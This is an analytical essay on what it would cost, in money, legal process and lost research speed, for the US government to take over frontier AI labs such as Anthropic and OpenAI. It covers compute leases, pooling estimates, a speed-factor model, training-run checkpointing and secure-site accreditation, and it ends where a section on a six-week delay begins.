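# The costs of turning private frontier AI labs into a government project

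## What would it mean to turn a private AI lab into a government project?

Nationalization means that a government takes ownership or operating control of a private company. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the word covers proposals for the United States to take over some or all of its frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters hope for tighter security, democratic control of a dangerous technology, or a public share of the profits. Some also expect that a single project with the state's money and legal powers would reach advanced AI before the separate companies could, and before China.

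The changeover itself would cause losses. Work may stop while new managers arrive, researchers may leave, investors may withhold money, and owners will demand payment and probably sue. The size of these losses would depend a good deal on what the government takes and which legal route it uses.

### What a lab consists of

Much of a frontier lab's most valuable property is stored in files. The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The code trains, tests and runs the models, and the data is what they learn from. Anyone with access can copy these files, and a government with a valid order could probably have copies within days.

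The files are worth much less without the staff. A training run is the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce a model. A good part of what a team knows about keeping a run working is tacit knowledge, which no one has written down. The government's power to take property does not cover employees, who can resign.

Compute, the processing capacity that a lab uses to train and run its models, is harder to get hold of for a different reason. The lab often does not own it. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) uses the filing's figures to show that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the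 end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The capacity is on other companies' balance sheets. It comes mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, with a further series of deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic is also setting up what amount to its own data centres, but partners secure the land, power and buildings, manage the sites and lease the compute to the company. Estimates of the whole commitment range from Forlini's $542–567 billion to the roughly $800 billion of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The filing's own measures overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments twice.

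A government that took every Anthropic share would acquire a company that rents its computing power. It would inherit the leases, along with suppliers who build competing models and who, as Anthropic warned its investors, could put their own compute needs first. Some of the contracts may be easy to leave. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus, worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, that either side could cancel, though later deals may have changed those terms. To guarantee access to the computers, the government would need the suppliers' consent or a separate legal power over them. The most likely one is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defence orders priority and direct supplies.

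Moving the work to government machines would also be complicated. Anthropic spreads its computing across four families of chips, using scheduling software that Forlini reports took years of investment to build. Anyone running the models elsewhere would need that software and the people who maintain it, or a substitute for both.

Google DeepMind poses nearly the opposite problem. Its parent company, Alphabet, owns both the lab and data centres, and designs its own chips. But DeepMind has no publicly traded shares of its own, and its headquarters are in London, where an American seizure order has no force.

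### The legal forms of a takeover

The forms differ most in two respects that matter for continuity: who employs the staff the morning after, and who owns the assets.

| Form of takeover | Who employs the staff | Who owns the weights, code and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the shares | The same company | The same company, with the government as shareholder |
| Compulsory taking of the shares | The same company, under directors whom the government chooses | The same company, with the government in control |
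| Compulsory taking of the assets | The old company, until the government or a contractor hires them | The government owns what it took; the old company keeps the rest |
| Temporary seizure, managers kept | In practice the same managers, acting for the government | The old owners, who lose control for a time |
| Rescue of a failing firm | A restructured company or a public agency | That company or agency, with the government as main owner |

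If a lab's owners won't sell, the government can resort to a taking, in which it appropriates private property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, normally the property's fair market value. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) explains that the government can take corporate stock as well as land and patents, and gives the example of a hypothetical company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all the shares would cost about $200 million, but taking 51 percent would cost $102 million and still let the government hire and fire the board.

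Taking control of the AI labs might cost even less, because voting power is separate from economic ownership. A nonprofit that holds 26 percent of OpenAI's stock appoints the entire board. At Anthropic, two special shares with no claim on the company's economic value determine who runs it. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the directors, and the other gives a founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes. Porcaro imagines the government taking only those two shares. He considers this a fairly novel approach that a court might distrust, and he expects lawsuits and departing engineers even if it worked. The approach would help continuity because almost nothing would formally change. The staff would keep their employer and the company would keep its leases, unless a supplier's contract lets the supplier end it when control changes.

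The US government has temporarily seized private companies during wartime. In April 1952, with a steel strike looming during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf until the Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful that June. Workers' legal status during a seizure is less clear than the table suggests. In a 1947 case over seized coal mines, the Court treated the miners as government employees while the seizure lasted.

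A rescue starts when a company can no longer cover its costs. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a new company bought the parts worth keeping, and the US Treasury received about 61 percent of the new company's shares. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. If the two companies fail in the financial markets, their research side would become a public body like the national laboratories, their data centres would operate like a regulated utility, and pay would follow that of the civil service. Civil service pay fits awkwardly with the national laboratory model, because most American national laboratories are owned by the government but run by private or university contractors, whose staff are not civil servants.

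Anthropic, at least, was nowhere near needing such a rescue in late 2026. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. But its compute commitments were several times that reserve, so a sharp fall in demand could still leave it needing a rescue.

The government can also steer a lab's decisions through rules, contracts and pressure without owning any of the lab. Many writers call this soft nationalization, but usage varies. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer also counts government equity stakes as "soft" and reserves "hard" for outright ownership.

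### Who has called for a government project

The most prominent official proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Motivated by competition with China, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task, as MeriTalk reported. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That implies a government programme that would include private companies without seizing them.

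*IV. The Project*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected this because he thought no start-up could keep such a technology from Chinese spies or should command it alone. He pictured a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. The project might be set up through defence contracting or as a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government. He thought literal nationalization was possible but unnecessary.

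The 2026 calls for nationalization start from other worries. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. When some readers took this for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want AI to be accountable to voters. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies.

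Calls from the right mostly stop short of a takeover. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in the labs, which he described as a partnership (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). OpenAI then proposed giving up 5 percent, according to press reports collected in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). In a letter published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 of the president's allies, including Steve Bannon, asked him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Senator Marsha Blackburn went furthest, with a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that phrase as contingency planning, which seems right for a clause in a draft.

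Thierer objects that government ownership would stifle competition and innovation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a US national project that races to build AI as one of four possible futures. They reject it as unacceptably dangerous because of the high risks of war and of losing control of the AI. The essay *Soft Nationalization* is sceptical on practical grounds because, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, the industry looks unlike anything governments have nationalized before.

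As of early December 2026, the United States had not nationalized any frontier lab. The Cairo Review found in mid-2026 that Washington was gaining early access to models and influence over their release, while the labs remained privately owned. In November, Porcaro was still discussing seizure as a hypothetical, and public investors bought shares in Anthropic. The administration does hold a stake in Intel, but Intel makes chips and does not train frontier models.

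### Which costs bear on speed

These proposals do not all depend on speed. Schneier and Sanders would accept limits on training based on its cost and benefit to the public, so a year's delay would hardly weaken their case. It would be a serious problem for the Commission, whose programme exists to win a race. Aschenbrenner falls somewhere between, because his argument depends at least as much on security and command as on speed.

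Testing the claim about speed requires separating transition costs from running costs. Transition costs are one-time losses caused by the changeover, such as weeks when a training run sits idle or a court fight over the seizure order. Running costs last as long as the project does, and include wages and rent on compute as well as any ongoing delays from slower purchasing or security restrictions.

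Two quantities describe how the changeover affects progress. Dead time, D, is the number of months of progress lost to the changeover. A lab that works at half its normal pace for four months loses two months of progress, so D = 2. The speed factor, r, is the project's rate of progress after the changeover divided by the rate the private labs would have had. Anything that permanently slows the project lowers r, including the loss of a researcher whom nobody of equal ability ever replaces. If a capable successor does take over, the progress lost while they learn the job counts toward D. Counting the same loss in both D and r would overstate the case against a takeover. If r is 1, the project never recovers its dead time, and if r is below 1, it falls further behind every month.

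Neither quantity directly includes money. Before its listing, Anthropic sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Porcaro, and a bill anywhere near that would matter greatly in deciding whether a takeover is worth it. But compensation transfers money from taxpayers to shareholders without using up chips or researchers' time. If the Treasury could borrow the sum and pay it overnight, the payment wouldn't delay any model. When machines sit idle, their capacity is lost to everyone, and they cost money as well. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.9 billion a month, and some of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

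Financial problems can still cause delays, though less immediately. Congress may take months to approve a very large payment, and investors who expect a seizure may stop financing new data centres before it happens. The loss of investment would be easy to miss at first. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so if nobody placed an order during the changeover, the shortage would appear a year or more later, perhaps well after the new management had declared the transition complete.

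## How much faster is a government project supposed to be?

People who want a government project because it would be faster mostly expect the speed to come from combining the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's lab, now part of SpaceX) each work with their own share of the world's AI chips and keep their methods from one another. A single project could use all of those chips for one model and one programme of research.

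### Where the speed would come from

Pooling compute would immediately let the project train a larger model than any lab could alone. That gain comes once, and afterwards the project has to buy new chips as the labs did. But researchers also use the chips for experiments, training small models to find out whether an idea works. A project with more chips could test more ideas every month for as long as it kept that advantage.

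The other expected gains are smaller or less certain. Public money could buy more chips, federal agencies could speed up permits for data centres and power plants, and the Defense Production Act could give the project priority for equipment. Researchers could also share what their companies had kept secret. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that sharing would help. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, and the two gains were mostly independent. A project could therefore probably combine one lab's data with another's design and keep most of both gains. However, the test models were tiny by frontier standards, and because the labs have hired from each other for years,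 they may have few large secrets left.

Ending duplicated experiments, which supporters sometimes list as a further advantage, is largely the same gain as pooling chips. The leading lab gets nothing today from a rival's chips, whether the rival uses them to repeat the leader's experiments or to run new ones. Moving those chips into the project provides the whole benefit, so adding a separate gain for avoided duplication would count it twice.

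### The two-year estimate

The most detailed public estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined a government-started project that consolidates private AI resources and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support and looked only at physical limits.

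One analysis concluded that a government project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic) by the end of 2027. That would be around 500 times the largest run known at the time, xAI's Grok 3, which used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take four and a half years, so a run of this size would otherwise arrive around the middle of 2029, a little under two years later.

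The arithmetic starts from the budget. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, or $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho took the higher figure for three years and set aside a fifth of it for costs other than hardware. They assumed that a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of chip capacity, improving by 30 percent a year:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

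A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, and training in a less precise number format doubles that speed, the run totals 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho reached a similar figure with a second method. They extrapolated Nvidia's sales to estimate how much AI hardware American companies would own by 2027 without a project, and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. That hardware would cost about $230 billion a year, nearly the same as the Apollo-sized budget. So even in 2025 the government was not expected to spend much more than the market, and most of the acceleration came from putting the hardware under one organisation. They estimated that consolidation alone would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest private effort, equivalent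 to about one year of scaling.

The original estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power now seems too low. That amount, more than New York City's average draw of 5.7 gigawatts, looked manageable because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could requisition electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. But OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. At that ratio, the project's 27 million H100 equivalents would need 30 gigawatts, or perhaps 17 with the more efficient chips of 2027. A training run spread over several sites could still get that much power, but federal help would then matter much more.

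Berg and Ho named other weaknesses themselves. A project might begin because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off much of the supply of chips. Buying on this scale would push up prices. A team also has to run tests at intermediate sizes to find what breaks before it can scale up by three orders of magnitude, and those tests take time however many chips it owns.

The bigger problem for the estimate is that private companies kept expanding their own compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If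 chips keep improving at the recent rate, twelve gigawatts would give OpenAI around 20 million H100 equivalents, about three quarters of the hardware that Berg and Ho assigned to the entire national project for that year.

Public money therefore adds much less than it seemed to in mid-2025. Chip production also limits what that money can buy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but a government that bid for more would in the short run mostly take chips from other buyers. The remaining reason to expect a government project to be faster is that it would pool the labs' resources.

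### How much compute there is to pool

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the world had roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of that capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are rough because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips.

| Lab | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Who owned the chips |
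|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mainly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under 2 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta's frontier lab | Around 1 million | Mainly Meta |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Mainly xAI |

Together that is a little over 6 million, or about three and a half times what the largest lab had, slightly less than Berg and Ho's four to five times. A narrower takeover would gain less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 2.5 times the largest lab's compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had only about 1.6 times OpenAI's.

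These multiples put the two-year claim in doubt. When compute grows fourfold a year, getting two years ahead takes 16 times the leading lab's capacity. Sixteen times OpenAI's 1.7 million is 27 million, far more than the world had running at the time. Even a project that took every AI chip on earth would have gained only about 1.6 years.

To get more compute than the labs' own share, the government would have to take it from people using it for something else. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and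 work in biology, robotics and image generation. Long-term contracts cover a lot of this capacity, and some of it is outside the United States.

A government project could also free up compute for research by cutting off the labs' customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on research into new capabilities and 19 percent on serving customers. If a project with that breakdown stopped serving customers, it would have about 30 percent more compute for research but no revenue.

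The market is also already pooling some compute, which leaves less for a later merger to add. OpenAI and Anthropic held 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and were growing faster than the industry. If they kept quadrupling each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. In 2026 Anthropic rented xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100 equivalents, which shifted compute from a trailing lab to a leading one without government involvement.

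### If ideas matter more than compute

Berg and Ho measured the size of training runs, but the speed factor depends on how quickly models improve, and in 2026 improvement no longer tracked training-run size. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Grok 3 had used about four times that much in early 2025. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting capability out of a given amount of compute. His compute figure covers most of the models but perhaps not the strongest. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

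Some of Kaplan's evidence appears in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of improvements in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than the company's o3 at predicting text but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences mean little, but a 12-point gap in favour of the model that was worse at predicting text is hard to reconcile with the idea that the biggest pretraining run produces the best model.

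*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical study by Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so algorithms account for about 56 percent of overall AI progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. 70 percent is a reasonable working figure.

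Pooling helps much less if compute drives only part of progress. Gaining two years of scaling by the end of 2027 would have meant four and a half years of scaling in two and a half, a speed factor of 1.8 if compute were all that mattered. If compute supplies only 30 percent of progress and pooling does nothing for the rest, the factor drops to 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.8, or 1.24. Under the same assumptions, consolidation alone gains one year of scaling and gives a factor of 1.12, which adds less than four months of overall progress.

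This goes too far, though, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff and four times the compute, algorithmic progress would be 1.87 times as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to the company's use of AI. Tadepalli applies the equation to this finding, arguing that the company would also have expanded its research compute to match, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once that expansion is included.

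Larsen and Dean's model supports the same conclusion. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. The cap would cut the share of compute spent on capabilities research roughly fourfold, from 64 percent in their example. Neither model is based on an experiment that quadrupled or quartered a lab's compute, so the exponents are educated guesses.

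Large training runs and good ideas also depend on each other. Many algorithmic improvements do little at small scale and help more as runs grow, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Patel and Han similarly think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company trains with, but still called compute an important foundation of AI research. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the argument for one enormous training run much more than the argument for giving researchers more chips.

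### What could cancel the gain

In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that combining Western compute would by itself speed up development. But they describe several other effects that could offset this gain, and conclude that the net effect on speed is unclear.

Bureaucracy could slow a government project down. A single project with government oversight would probably need more approvals. Frontier research depends on thousands of small decisions, such as which experiment to run, which bug to fix and whom to promote, so a modest delay on each would add up.

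Reduced innovation could also slow a government project. Competing labs make different bets, and the private frontier moves at the pace of whichever lab bet well and is best run that year. A merged project has one management, and if it backs the wrong approach, no rival is there to demonstrate a better one. Hadshar and Davidson note that teams inside a project could still compete with each other. That would preserve some of the variety, though the teams would share a budget and management.

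China's reaction could matter in two ways. It might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. If centralization provoked a blockade, the resulting delay would count against the project's own speed. Or China might merge its own labs and go faster, which would leave the American speed factor unchanged but shrink the lead it was meant to produce. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that China could centralize more quickly and efficiently than the United States, and they tentatively think that merging the American labs would not significantly raise the United States' chance of finishing first.

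They put no numbers on any of this. Their stronger objection to a single project, that it would concentrate power, has no bearing on speed. But the argument about speed can work without large numbers. If the gain from pooling were 40 percent, a loss of about 30 percent in the organisation's efficiency would cancel it.

### Ranges for the speed factor

A rough formula brings these pieces together. Let c be the project's compute as a multiple of what the leading private lab would have had, and l its effective research labour on the same basis. Let q be the fraction of its potential pace that the project keeps after bureaucracy, security rules and the loss of competing approaches. Then:

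r = (0.3 + 0.7 × c^0.45 × l^0.55 + 0.1 × log₄ c) × q

The 0.3 is the contribution of training compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate after the merger. The middle term is algorithmic progress, sped up by extra research compute and labour. The last term inside the brackets is the one-time jump from a larger training run, spread over three years.

| Case | Compute (c) | Labour (l) | Pace kept (q) | Speed factor (r) |
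|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 | 1 | 0.65–0.8 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75–0.9 | 1.1–1.3 |
| High | 4 | 1–1.5 | 1 | 1.7–2.0 |

The low case assumes the government merges only OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs the merged project badly enough that Hadshar and Davidson's worries come true. The middle case adds Google DeepMind's compute, which requires Alphabet's cooperation or a legal way around it, and assumes moderate losses from the new organisation. The high case uses the lower end of Berg and Ho's pooling multiple (a little more than the five labs' combined compute in 2025) and assumes no organisational loss. Its upper end also assumes effective labour grows by half, since the project would inherit several labs' researchers and could run more AI agents on the pooled chips. Adding every lab's staff at full value would produce a much higher number, but it would mean that merging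 three equal labs triples the speed of research, which is hard to believe.

The values of c come from estimates of real hardware. The values of q matter most, but they are judgements, because nobody has measured how a merged, government-run lab performs. In the middle case, r falls to 1 once the project loses 30 percent of its potential pace. Even with four times the compute, a loss of a little over 40 percent brings r down to 1.

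## What would happen to training runs in progress?

The takeover would first delay the models that the labs were training that day. A large run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a lab could stop one halfway and resume it later without losing most of that money. Hardware breaks so often that engineers build every large run to restart from a saved file. Longer delays would come from problems that a saved file can't fix, such as missing engineers, lapsed contracts or an order to move to a secure site.

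### How a large run keeps going

A single chip would need thousands of years to train a frontier model, so engineers divide the model and its data among tens of thousands of chips, often GPUs (graphics processing units, the type Nvidia sells for AI). In each step of training, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start the next step together. With about 100,000 chips, a step takes roughly 20 seconds. Since each step needs results from every chip, one broken chip can halt all the others.

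To limit the damage, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which the run can restart. A checkpoint includes the weights, the run's place in the data, and the records of recent changes kept by the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. *MoFa* (2025), a study on predicting the speed of such runs, describes the usual response to a failure. The system detects the fault, isolates the faulty machine and resumes from the latest checkpoint.

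*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a run on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times during 54 days of training, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these stops, 47 were planned, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the rest. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training and needed significant intervention by staff only three times.

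Later systems lose even less work per failure. Engineers used to save a checkpoint every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, because saving more often held up training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese company behind TikTok that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. A three-month run on this system, using 9,600 GPUs, spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful work.

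Larger runs fail more often and take longer to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs at Meta fails every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. Meta divided the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each holding a full copy of the model, so that when a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80 percent. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) also warn that restarts can take up most of the training time on more than 100,000 GPUs, and they propose a different way to continue training after a failure.

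So a government order to stop would cost a run:

time lost = time the machines sit idle + work since the last checkpoint + time to restart

The delay to a training run would depend almost entirely on how long the halt lasts. A two-week halt would set a run back 14 days, plus at most half an hour of lost work and about 10 minutes to restart. If the order came with an hour's notice, engineers could save a checkpoint first and lose no work.

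### What an idle day costs

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations as an example. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the number format commonly used for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that, 100,000 of them would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Nvidia's newer B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same format. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, it would finish in 13 days. Rental prices for both chips come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

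| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second, per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Rental price per chip-hour, late November 2026 | $2.95 | $9.52 |
| Length of the run on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 13 days |
| Cost of one idle day for 100,000 chips | $7.1 million | $23 million |

At these prices, losing half an hour of work costs about $150,000 on H100s and just under $500,000 on B200s. A two-week halt costs about $100 million on H100s and about $320 million on B200s.

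The B200 figure is probably too high for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had at least a million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It therefore paid at most about $2.60 an hour per H100 equivalent, compared with more than $4 at the B200 price. Short-term rental prices vary by source and by week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October buyers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that by late November some sellers had more servers than they could rent out.

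These sums also assume that the chips sit idle during the halt. If the lab can use them for experiments or to serve customers, much of the money isn't wasted, though the model still arrives late.

### What the saved files leave out

A run also depends on people who can work out why it fails. Automation handles most broken chips, but some faults corrupt the calculations without producing an error message. On a Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar's team traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion numbers had suddenly become enormous. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind a similar fault.

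Engineers also keep changing a run while it is under way. ByteDance's records for three months of training jobs include 9,582 deliberate restarts, mostly to improve the code or test new settings. Staff sometimes rerun a few earlier steps to check that the new code gives exactly the same results. Meta changed the mix of training data several times during the Llama 3 run.

If the engineers resigned, a training run might continue for a while without them. Llama 3's training run needed major manual intervention only about once every 18 days. But the next fault that needed an engineer could stop the run until someone who understood the system could be found, and a replacement might not notice a fault that damaged the model without stopping the run.

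Access to the checkpoints is a simpler problem. To load one, the staff need accounts with the cloud company, the keys that decrypt the files, and a contract that still entitles them to the chips. A government that took the shares would normally get all three with the company. If it took only the assets, it would have to agree terms and set up accounts as a new customer. A cooperative cloud company could probably arrange temporary access within days, but the government might have to go to court to compel an unwilling one.

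A lab could also lose its licences to publishers' archives. Under US law, the holder of an ordinary, non-exclusive copyright licence generally can't transfer it without the copyright owner's consent. Buying the lab's shares usually avoids this problem because the same company still holds the licence. If the government bought the lab's assets instead, it could still use the material, because federal law lets copyright owners sue the United States for compensation but not for an injunction. Losing a licence would therefore mostly cost money, though it could delay training if the lab relied on a publisher's servers for a continuing supply of new material.

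### Changing the owner or moving the machines

A training run can continue while lawyers transfer the lab's shares to the government, as long as the staff, contracts and machines stay in place. New managers might still order a pause to inspect the work, or a court might freeze operations, but neither delay would have a technical cause.

Moving a run to another site is harder, though copying the files would take little time. The weights of the 2-trillion-parameter model in Meta's example would occupy about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The optimizer's records take up about six times as much space, according to Wan's team, so a full checkpoint would be roughly 28 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link could transfer it in under 40 minutes.

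The new site would need enough suitable chips and the power to run them. At the ratio for OpenAI's data centres, 100,000 H100s need about 110 megawatts. If the new machines were arranged differently, engineers would also have to divide the checkpoint differently, and mistakes in doing this are one cause of stalled jobs at ByteDance. Moving between chip families would be harder still, because code written for Google's chips doesn't run unchanged on Nvidia's.

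Some faults appear only at full scale. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 GPUs. Tests on two to four servers went well, but with about 60 servers the storage system became a bottleneck. Lablup found that no single team could have isolated the cause. A frontier cluster is about 200 times larger, so a government project that moved to a new site should expect problems that did not appear in its small tests.

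At a secure site, the government must also accredit the building, certifying that it meets security standards, before staff can handle classified information there. For rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, Intelligence Community Directive 705 requires an official to approve a security plan before construction and to accredit the finished room. The computer system needs separate authorization.

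Microsoft's work on a top-secret version of OpenAI's GPT-4 suggests how long the whole process could take. In May 2024, the company told Bloomberg that it had spent 18 months preparing the model for a top-secret cloud with no internet connection, which included converting an existing supercomputer in Iowa. When Microsoft switched the service on, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. The project only had to run a finished model for government users, which takes far fewer chips than training a new one. But Microsoft was working at a commercial pace, and a national emergency project might get faster decisions.

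The government also sets the accreditation rules that could delay training. Directive 705 allows agency heads to grant waivers, and the project could continue in its existing buildings while contractors prepared a secure site. Training would pause for accreditation only if officials required it. Anyone who wants a takeover mainly to keep the model weights from foreign spies would have reason to insist on a pause, since the weights would be no safer until the move was complete.

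### Anthropic's six-week delay

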